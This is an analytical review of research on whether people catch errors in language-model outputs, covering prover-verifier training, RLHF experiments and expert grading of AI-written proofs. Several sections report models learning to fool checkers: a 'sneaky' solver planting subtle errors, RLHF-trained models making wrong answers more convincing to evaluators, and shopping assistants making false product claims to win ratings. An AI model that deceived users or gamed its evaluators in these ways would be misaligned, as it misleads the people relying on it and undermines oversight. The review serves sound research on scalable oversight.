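The researchers started with a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from maths solutions written by people, and gave it grade-school word problems. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earn a reward. A program rewarded any solution whose final answer was right, regardless of the working.

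The model became much better at the problems. Its solutions also grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, its working was mostly unintelligible even when the answer was right.

The researchers then gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. Contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each version of the model, and did not learn whether their judgements were right. The researchers dropped four people who did no better than guessing and collected 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the heavily trained model as on those from less trained versions. They also took longer to reach correct judgements.

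Because half of the solutions were wrong, discrimination is 1 minus twice the error rate. If errors doubled from 15% to 30%, for example, discrimination would fall from 0.70 to 0.40. The error rate combines misses with false alarms, so some of the extra errors may be cases where people rejected correct solutions they could not follow. The decline was steepest on problems the model could not solve reliably, the ones a user most needs to check.

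### Training against a small verifier

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained the solver alongside a verifier, a model that had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round had four steps:

1. The solver writes many solutions, some right and some wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
3. The solver trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
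4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and begin the next round, with both models back in their original state.

A program still decided which solutions were right. Let V be a solution's verifier score minus the average score in its batch. The solver's reward was

- V, if V is positive and the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V, if V is positive and the solution does not fit the role
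- −1, if V is zero or negative.

A correct solution with confusing working is therefore penalized like any other unconvincing solution. The sneaky role stops the solver from succeeding through good presentation alone, because wrong solutions that fool the verifier in one round are used to train it in the next.

The sneaky solver's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so Shawna is 9 and her father is 45. In an early round, the solver made an arithmetic error, multiplying 5 by 9 and getting 36. In a later round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplied 15 by 5 to get 75. As with the jacket taxed at its old price, the reader has to check the solution against the problem to find that mistake.

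By the end of training, people judged the helpful solver's solutions as accurately as those of the original model. The solver's accuracy improved about half as much as it would have with training only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". Its size depends partly on when training stops, because an earlier version of the model trained only for correct answers would have been less accurate but easier to check.

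People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but the evidence is weak. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may simply have become tired or careless.

The method worked with verifiers that had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the solver's computing power. Training became unstable when that fraction was 1/10,000. When the verifier was as large as the solver, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. The researchers suspect that a solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they may also have chosen poor training settings for these sizes.

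### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the main model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

Wen and colleagues applied this method to two small models with about seven billion parameters each. Llama 2 answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices, while DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs for coding challenges. For the passage questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing its two simplest tests. People in a pilot had checked programs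 similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Participants did not know which version of a model had produced an output, and none judged the same question twice.

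| Reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people judging the model's answers after its training were wrong more than half the time.

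A drop in obvious errors cannot explain the higher miss rates here, because the last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, and total accuracy hardly moved. When a model does stop making obvious errors, a higher miss rate can be harmless. Suppose a model makes 20 obvious errors, of which people accept 10%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they accept 70%. They accept 16 of the 40, or 40%. If training removes the obvious errors, they accept 14 of 20, or 70%, although fewer errors get through.

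Wen and colleagues do not report how often people accepted right outputs, but their other figures allow an estimate. If c is the share of outputs that are right, A the approval rate, E the share of mistaken judgements and R the acceptance rate for right outputs, then

A − E = c(2R − 1).

If the share of outputs that are right (c) stays the same, the change in the share of right outputs that people approve (R) is (ΔA − ΔE) / 2c, where ΔA is the change in overall approval and ΔE is the change in people's error rate. For programs, R barely changed. For passages, assuming half of the answers were right, R rose by about 2 points with the general reward and fell by about 10 with the other. The extra approval therefore went almost entirely to wrong outputs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

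Training changed the model's outputs in ways that may explain this difference. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when arguing for wrong answers, and contradictions were the clue that helped people most in the experiment by Si and colleagues. After training, its arguments were more consistent and seemed better supported, while its programs were harder to read and had fewer of the faults people look for first. Nobody had asked the model to be persuasive, unlike in the one-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested.

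The rises of 18 to 24 points in how often evaluators accepted wrong outputs are unlikely to be due to chance. Each rate is based on roughly 100 wrong outputs, so the rises are about three times their standard errors. Most evaluators became less accurate, including nine of the ten programmers. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so their drop in accuracy was not due to less effort.

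### What each reward selected for

Both papers suggest that selecting outputs that look right can make errors harder to see. If training rewards any output that passes a check, the model learns to make more of the errors the check misses. Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only model needs a different explanation, because its reward did not depend on how its written steps looked.

| Reward | Model's accuracy | People's checking |
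|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues: right final answer | Rose most | Nearly twice as many errors |
| Kirchner and colleagues: right and convincing to the verifier | Rose about half as much | As accurate as at the start |
| Kirchner and colleagues: convincing to the verifier | Fell sharply by the end of each round | No significant change across rounds |
| Wen and colleagues: predicted approval or simple tests | Barely changed | Accepted 18–24 points more wrong outputs |
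| Wen and colleagues: right answer or all tests passed | Rose | Much smaller rise in wrong outputs accepted |

The first and last rows seem to conflict, since both reward only correctness. One possible reason is that the maths reward checked a single number and did not constrain the rest of the text, while tests check what the whole program does. For the passages, Wen and colleagues found that the arguments this training produced were mostly unconvincing, so people often answered that they were unsure. Kirchner and colleagues may also have trained for longer, since their solutions became unintelligible only late in training.

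The setup in the third row is the most similar to training on approval, and people did not become measurably worse at checking in it. However, this finding comes from the same flawed pilot as the result on sneaky solutions. The verifier also learned from the solver's latest errors after every round, whereas Wen and colleagues kept their reward model fixed. Regular updates might prevent some of the harm, but neither paper tested this with approval training.

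### Time, skill and model size

Neither paper varied the time limit, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without one. Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely on the model's own account of the text. The programmers had a looser limit of ten minutes and used about nine, but still accepted 18 percentage points more wrong programs.

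Wen and colleagues trained their evaluators and kept only 35 of 45 for the passages and 10 of 20 for the programs, partly by removing people who blindly agreed with the model. Careless crowdworkers therefore don't explain the results, but experts might have done better, which the study didn't test.

The two papers used models of very different sizes, but their tasks and rewards also differed, so we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of models and found that larger models with more of this training still failed on some tasks that people find easy. Size and training changed together in that comparison, so the effect of size is hard to isolate there too.

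### An objection to the approval experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found what they consider major bugs. During training, the model was given only the opening of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by making its answers sound correct.

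They repeated the training with the general reward, the full passages, the newer Llama 3.1 and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the failure to learn, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model or its prompt.

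Wen and colleagues replied that they hid the passage from the reward model deliberately, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They added that much training software cuts long inputs short. But their paper had described the set-up as standard training and mentioned neither restriction, so the study is much weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appeared.

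The human results still hold for these particular models. Chandna and colleagues didn't have people check their repaired model's answers, so its remaining errors might be easier or harder to spot. They also looked less closely at the programs, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problem descriptions, and they doubted that the cuts explained most of the effect. The result for programs is therefore the more reliable one, though it depends on ten evaluators and simulated approval.

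### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A later experiment, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem of missing information by training small Llama models as shopping assistants that could always see the full list of product features, while their customers could not. When the models were rewarded for immediate satisfaction, ratings rose, but the average value of customers' choices fell below zero, so on average customers would have done better to buy nothing. The assistants made false claims about products that did not meet customers' needs. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and real value rose.

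A larger language model played the customers and raters during training, so these figures do not measure human errors. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people, who made better choices and were more satisfied when the assistant had learned from simulated outcomes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a shopping task, where top ratings and misleading language both increased after approval training.

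Studies of legibility have mostly used weaker models in place of human checkers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models the opening parts of 84,396 reasoning traces and recorded how often they could then reach the right answer. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to write less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39). Of the four most accurate models, two ranked ninth and eleventh for usefulness, but the other two ranked first and third, so the results only partly support the abstract's stronger claim that the traces of the highest-performing models rank lowest.

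*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines a similar question about training by testing whether a second model can work out the same answer from the first model's reasoning. As its title indicates, rewarding right answers does not ensure that it can.

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for readers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tried this and made solutions look easier to follow without losing accuracy, but left tests with people to future work.

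In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants rated DeepSeek R1's traces as harder to understand and more tiring than summaries, explanations or correct traces generated by a program. They did not look for errors, and the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that people's preferences can be a poor predictor of how well they catch errors.

No later experiment seems to have measured how well people check a current model's answers before and after its training. Kirchner and colleagues' result on training only for correctness may matter more now than in 2024, because developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding right final answers. However, users of the leading closed models see only summaries of the models' reasoning, which could be easier to check or could leave out the step with the mistake.

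## Mathematicians rating and grading proofs written by language models

A problem that asks for a proof states the conclusion in advance, so a flawed proof ends in the same true statement as a sound one, and readers can find the difference only in the steps. Since 2023, mathematicians have read thousands of proofs by language models, some as users rating the models' replies and others as graders marking proofs for a dataset or benchmark. Their ratings and grades show what they accepted, but it is much harder to work out how many errors they missed.

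### Ratings by people who used the models

In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked people with mathematical training, from undergraduates to professors, to prove undergraduate theorems with a language model's help. Participants used InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 without knowing which was which. The 54 problems came from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, and covered six topics, including number theory and topology.

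Participants could send up to 20 messages about a problem. They then went back through the conversation and rated every reply on two scales:

| Score | Mathematical correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mathematical content | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical error, or several small ones | Unlikely to help or hurt |
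| 4 | Minor errors, but mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
| 5 | One or two minor errors, almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

The researchers received 25 entries with 261 interactions, which they released as a dataset called MathConverse. They stored nothing that could identify anyone, so the 25 entries may come from fewer than 25 people. Ratings for correctness and helpfulness were closely correlated (0.83), with some exceptions. One GPT-4 reply that was full of errors scored 2 for correctness but 4 for helpfulness, because it had the outline of a correct proof and named a useful theorem.

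Before each problem, participants also rated how confident they were that they could solve it alone, again from 0 to 6. An appendix describes three wrong replies that people with a confidence of 3 or less rated "completely correct". William Hart, a number theorist and co-author, explains the error in each. One reply gave a polynomial the wrong degree, and another assumed that a matrix must equal its own transpose. In the third, only some of the terms in a sum were clearly divisible by 4, so the argument failed unless n was even. The sum appears to be the expansion of (2k + 1)ⁿ. If k = 1 and n = 3, its terms are 1, 6, 12 and 8, and 6 is not divisible by 4.

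Hart found a similar mistake when he asked GPT-4 to prove that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no whole-number solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 correctly noted that a must be odd, wrote it as 2k + 1 and expanded aⁿ as 1 + 2kn + 4s. It then rewrote the original equation as 1 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ, leaving out the 1 added to aⁿ. This makes the left side odd and the right side even, so the theorem seems to follow. The same mistake would also "prove" that 1 + 3 is not 4. Hart calls the step "beguiling", and a reader who checks only whether each line looks plausible could easily miss it.

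Timothy Gowers, another coauthor and a Fields Medalist, found that GPT-4 often justified wrong examples with arguments whose flaws were "very obvious" to a trained mathematician. Someone unsure of the subject may not see them.

About a month later, the researchers asked some of the experienced participants what they had done when they could not tell whether a reply was right. One had looked up facts and proofs. Another admitted to often being "too lazy to check the model's lengthy response". This participant had asked for a sharper error estimate for a method of approximating numbers by fractions, accepted the one the model supplied, and discovered it was false only when rating the conversation at the end. Most users never do such a review and might have kept the false estimate. A third participant compared the task to marking homework, which is easy when everything is right or everything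 is wrong and harder when valid arguments surround a mistake.

Two of the study's problems also contained accidental errors. One was a theorem that any irrational number has infinitely many close approximations by fractions of positive whole numbers, which is false for negative numbers. The other was meant to list every solution of nˣ + nʸ = nᶻ but left out n = 0. Collins and colleagues kept both problems in the study to see whether anyone would notice. They found no significant difference in how participants behaved on these problems, and report that experienced mathematicians tended to supply the correct conditions from memory. Very few people can have seen either problem, so this evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests that experts may miss an error in a statement because they already know the correct version.

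These ratings don't show how often people missed errors, because a reply rated "completely correct" might still contain an error that nobody noticed. Hart checked the examples in the appendix, but the researchers left an outside check of the conversations to future work. The three wrong replies therefore show only that such misses happen.

### Two judges for the same proof

Grading is closer to a checking experiment, because the grader's whole task is to find errors. But nobody has an answer key for a new proof, so researchers usually treat the grade as the correct answer. They can still learn something about the graders by having two of them mark the same proof independently.

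*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The 1,010 problems came mostly from school competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Thirteen judges, who had all competed in the IMO or been finalists in their country's selection for it, marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. They had the official solution where one was available, and could decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They judged 43% of the proofs correct.

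About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs at rate e, independently of the other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − e)² + e², which gives e ≈ 5%.

This treats misses and false alarms as equally common. But when the project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements, most turned out to come from errors that one judge had overlooked. Suppose that all of them did, and that judges never rejected a sound proof. Let q be the share of proofs that are flawed and m the miss rate. A judge then rejects q(1 − m) of all proofs, which is 57%, and two judges disagree on 2qm(1 − m) of them. Substituting the first figure into the second leaves

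0.096 = 2 × 0.57 × m, so m ≈ 8%.

On these assumptions, about 12% of the proofs a judge marked correct would contain an error. The true figures could well be higher, because both calculations assume the judges' mistakes are unrelated. If some errors are hard for everyone to see, two judges will often miss the same ones, and each shared miss counts as an agreement.

The judges seldom knew when they might be wrong. They could mark a grade as uncertain, but did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. If they did so equally rarely for the double-graded proofs, then in at least two thirds of the disagreements neither judge had marked the grade as uncertain. The incorrect solutions rarely included a warning either. Of more than 1,700 that the researchers analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

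Dekoninck and colleagues also report that GPT-5 reached "human level" as a judge, because it matched the human verdict on 89.3% of a test set, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five attempts, and two people agreed with each other 90.4% of the time. That agreement rate doesn't show how often the people were right. If 5% of the human verdicts are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only 95% of them.

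### AI summaries for the judges

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing judges a summary of possible gaps and mistakes in the proof, written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They told o4-mini not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. That is encouraging, but such opinions can be unreliable, as Buçinca and colleagues found.

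A summary could also bias the judges, who might reject a sound proof because of a spurious objection or check less carefully when the summary raised no objections. To test for this, the researchers also had o4-mini grade proofs and compared how often it agreed with the judges before and after the judges began receiving summaries. Agreement did not change significantly, so the researchers concluded that the summaries had not biased the judges.

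This test is indirect because agreement with o4-mini can stay the same while the judges' accuracy changes. For example, o4-mini might accept two proofs as a grader, one flawed and one sound. If the summary of the flawed proof doesn't mention the error, a judge who would have found it might accept the proof, which adds one agreement. If the summary of the sound proof lists a trivial gap, a judge might reject the proof, which removes one. Total agreement would be unchanged, although the summaries had caused one missed error and one false alarm. Useful summaries could also leave total agreement unchanged. They should bring judges closer to o4-mini on the errors it detects, but the time they save might help judges find errors it misses, which would lower agreement.

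The proofs also changed during the project, because the researchers added harder competitions when the models did too well and replaced one of the six models partway through. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate those changes from the effect of the summaries. A better test would assign summaries to proofs at random and have a second group of experts examine the same proofs at length.

The choice of model to write the judges' summaries also matters. O4-mini had written 1,615 of the proofs, more than any other model, and it graded its own proofs correctly 81.3% of the time, less often than it did those of the other three models tested. If its summaries had the same weakness, they helped judges least with the largest group of proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that an automatic grader built on o3 sometimes gave high marks to solutions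 that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. Human readers might make the same mistake, and a summary from such a model would not help them catch it.

### How Cohen's kappa corrects for chance

Raw agreement can flatter graders. If two people each reject 90% of proofs at random, without reading them, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a standard correction for two graders, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

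κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two graders' verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two graders mark 100 proofs. Both accept 20, both reject 60, and each accepts another 10 that the other rejects, so they agree on 80%. Each accepts 30% of the proofs, so by chance both would accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and both would reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

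The table shows how kappa changes with the share of proofs that graders accept, although they disagree on 20 proofs in every case.

| Share each grader accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 30% | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 0.52 |
| 12% | 2 | 78 | 20 | 80% | 0.05 |

Real data can resemble the extreme case in the last row. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of experts judge whether points in human-written reviews of scientific papers were correct. They agreed 84.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12, presumably because they judged nearly all the points correct. Kappa can therefore be low even when graders seldom disagree, if one verdict is rare.

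### Three experts on graduate proofs

*GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. Eleven of the 63 problems asked for graduate-level proofs. Three evaluators who had long taught and graded graduate mathematics compared each proof with a reference solution, without knowing which model had written it. Each evaluator scored the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, then converted their own scores into verdicts of correct or incorrect. The table gives kappa for each pair of evaluators.

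| Pair of evaluators | Problem alone | Model told to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| First and third | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Second and third | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The evaluators accepted about a quarter of the proofs on average. If the second and third each accepted that share, their kappas of 0.57 and 0.52 mean they agreed on about 84% and 82% of the proofs and disagreed on nine or ten of the 55 in each column. For comparison, the 90.4% agreement in the Open Proof Corpus corresponds to a kappa of about 0.80.

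The evaluators in *GTBench* may have agreed less often because graduate proofs are harder to judge, but the samples are too small to conclude much about any one pair. With 55 proofs, a kappa near 0.57 has a margin of error of about ±0.25, which covers most of the differences in the table.

Length may have contributed to the disagreements. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's proofs averaged 3,976 words, and 7,611 when it was told to reason step by step, while GPT-5's averaged 243 and 310. The evaluators reported trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers. But one pair of evaluators agreed more often on the step-by-step proofs than on the others, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

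### What a disagreement can reveal

If a proof is simply right or wrong, then when two graders disagree about it, exactly one of them is wrong. Two graders who disagree on 9.6% of proofs therefore have an average error rate of at least 4.8%, whether or not their mistakes are related. The disagreement rate doesn't give an upper limit, because both graders could have missed errors in any number of the proofs they agree on.

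Disagreement between graders also doesn't show which one was wrong, or whether that grader missed an error or raised a false alarm. Researchers sometimes find out by examining the cases. The coordinator of the Open Proof Corpus traced most disagreements to overlooked errors. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) reports a similar pattern for student proofs, where two human graders often disagreed because one had missed an error.

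For other proofs, both graders may have seen the same gap but disagreed about how much it mattered. The scoring in *GTBench* allows this, since one evaluator could convert a score of 0.5 to "correct" and another to "incorrect". In signal detection terms, they would have the same skill but different criteria. Nader and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to differing ideas of partial credit. The kappa of 0.57 therefore doesn't measure what share of the errors the experts overlooked.

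*IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, asked graders more specific questions. Several people independently graded the answers to 18 problems, giving 144 pairwise comparisons. Graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. On overall progress, scored from 0 to 3, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time (kappa 0.40) and came within one point 89.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement over logic may again reflect different standards for what counts as incorrect. But the end result of a proof is known from the start, so the reader has to check the logic.

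### Proofs on which the referees agree

Some datasets keep only the proofs on which experts agree. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the disagreements that could reveal a missed error. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built such a set from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems problems from mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each of 39 solutions by four AI systems. The researchers dropped one system, whose proofs each had a large number of errors, and then kept only solutions that every referee considered essentially flawless or every referee sent back for major revisions. That left 16 solutions, 13 of them flawed.

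If the four systems had contributed about equally, around 29 solutions would have remained after the first cut. About 13 of those would then have been dropped because the referees disagreed or gave an intermediate rating. The paper does not report how many were dropped for these reasons, which would have been useful evidence about the referees.

The referees' reports could support a better estimate of missed errors, because they describe particular errors and the labels that Barkallah and colleagues made from them record who raised each one. Ecologists use similar records from two rounds of trapping to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one referee finds ten errors, another finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second referee found 40% of the first one's errors. If that referee also found 40% of all the errors, there are 8 / 0.4 = 20 in total. The two referees together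 listed 14, so both missed the other six. The estimate would be too low if some errors are harder than others for everybody to find, but it would still include some of the errors that all the referees missed, which agreement figures leave out. The paper reports 24 distinct errors in the 16 solutions, but not how many referees found each one.

### Checking proofs that had received full marks

Researchers could also look for errors in proofs that experts had approved. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. They had a language model check each proof repeatedly, first as a whole and then in smaller and smaller parts, and reject it as soon as any check found an error. They tested this method on 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems that human graders had already marked out of 7, counting only those with full marks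 as correct.

When a model rejected a solution that had full marks, the benchmark counted this as an error. The researchers read a number of these cases for each model and decided whether the model or the grade was right. They called an objection critical if it identified a serious error or a gap that would be hard to fill, minor if the flaw was easy to repair, and nonsense if it rested on a misunderstanding.

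| Checking model | Cases read | Critical | Minor | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

For the three stronger models, about half or more of the supposed false alarms pointed to critical errors in solutions that human graders had passed. The rows can't be added together because different models may have flagged the same solutions.

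GPT-5-mini rejected 15% of all the solutions with full marks. If the 20 cases were typical of these rejections and half of them had critical errors, then roughly 7.5% of the solutions with full marks were flawed. That is somewhat below the 12% that the disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus suggest. The two datasets have different problems and graders, and both estimates rest on strong assumptions, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

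The 7.5% is the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, not a miss rate, because it also depends on how many flawed proofs the graders received. It excludes errors that both the graders and GPT-5-mini missed, since Huang and colleagues did not re-read the proofs that the model accepted. They also knew the model's objections when they made their decisions, and finding that the human labels were wrong supports the case for their method. A fairer check would mix approved and rejected proofs and hide the original graders' and the model's verdicts from the new graders.

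*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a related set of Olympiad-level proofs and an automatic grader for them, and reports something similar in milder terms. The grader showed some ability to identify details that people might overlook, but it missed some high-level logical errors and was too harsh on unusual but correct solutions. The paper recommends using it alongside human graders.

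No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to reliably measure how often mathematicians miss errors in AI proofs. Measuring this would require planting errors in sound proofs, as Zhou and colleagues did with their short solutions, or having new experts re-grade a random sample of both the approved and the rejected proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports some further cases from research papers, where a checking program found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints that OpenAI had reviewed and released.

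## Errors that reviewers missed in AI-written research proofs

During 2026, several AI-written research proofs turned out to contain errors after someone had already checked them. Nobody planted the errors or knows how many there were, so these cases cannot give a miss rate. They do show how mistakes get through in proofs of new results, where the reader usually has no official solution to compare the proof with, unlike many graders of competition proofs.

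### Ten questions from mathematicians' own research

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posed ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already answered each in about five pages or less, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that no AI system could look them up. They tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, and each question's author commented on the best solutions.

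Two of the best solutions were correct or essentially correct, and one of them improved on the author's own. The other eight questions produced a variety of defects:

| Question by | Subject | Defects in the AI solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Hairer | Stochastic analysis | Assumed a false statement and correctly deduced the wrong answer from it |
| Nelson | Representation theory | Solved an easier problem, or relied on a "standard" result that never holds |
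| Williams | Algebraic combinatorics | Gave a trivial answer that the question had ruled out, or answered a related question that was already solved |
| Srivastava | Polynomials | Used a false formula, then asserted without details that the proof could be finished |
| Blumberg | Algebraic topology | Left steps sketchy; other attempts cited lemmas, and once a whole paper, that do not exist |
| Spielman | Graph theory | Ended in a vague sketch, or offered only a partial result and admitted as much |
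| Weinberger | Lattices in Lie groups | Relied on a false lemma |
| Abouzaid | Symplectic geometry | Joined correct pieces that did not fit together |

Several authors knew that a proof had to be wrong before they found the faulty line. Weinberger saw that the AI proofs used only two properties of the spaces. He knew of an example with both properties where the conclusion is false, so those properties alone could not prove it. Nelson saw that one strategy fails even in the simplest case, then looked for the first line that claimed more than is generally true.

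Abouzaid's question was about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The AI proofs smoothed it near each corner and each edge but did not discuss whether the changes at the corners were compatible with those at the edges, so he knew there must be a gap. Finding it took a careful reading. One proof claimed that the regions around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, although every edge ends at a corner.

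A reader without this knowledge has to check the proof line by line, and the layout may not help. Boldt (2026) notes in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that referees of a later First Proof batch complained that the proofs gave exhausting detail on routine steps and too little on new ones. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes crucial mistakes deep inside tedious calculations, where they are easy to miss.

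Suspicious wording is an unreliable guide too. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) used a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to generate eight proofs for three of the questions. They did not confirm any invented citations, but every proof rested on at least one important claim with no justification. They then had a program look for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and asked a language model whether each claim needed a proof. This caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrase, including one that applied a real theorem in a setting it does not cover. The test included no sound proofs, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

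*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organisers did not grade the solutions that others sent in. OpenAI posted ten solutions, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the number was about five after expert review. At least one wrong proof may therefore have convinced people at the company, although "about five" is too vague to be sure.

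Newer systems do much better. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in a third batch, released in October 2026, the best system produced passing solutions to nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra to seven. A solution passed if the referees' average score for correctness was at least 0.5, so it could pass without convincing all of them.

### Mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe OSVerify, a program they built at Stanford to check proofs. One part searches for possible errors by repeatedly splitting a proof in two and examining each piece with the whole proof still available. The other part takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as a false alarm, a minor error or an error serious enough to invalidate the proof.

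OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all on central problems in their fields. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, and the main conclusions still held after revision. Shurui Liu, who wrote the notes, also helped develop OSVerify.

A table in the notes attributes the oversight to "OpenAI's internal model", and Nie and colleagues also write that OpenAI's internal models overlooked the mistakes. Neither passage mentions a human reviewer, so the phrase "internal review" may not mean that mathematicians at OpenAI had read the papers. On this evidence, one AI system missed errors that another found, so the case provides little evidence about how well people read proofs. Nie and colleagues do suggest that human experts might have needed substantial effort to find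 the same mistakes.

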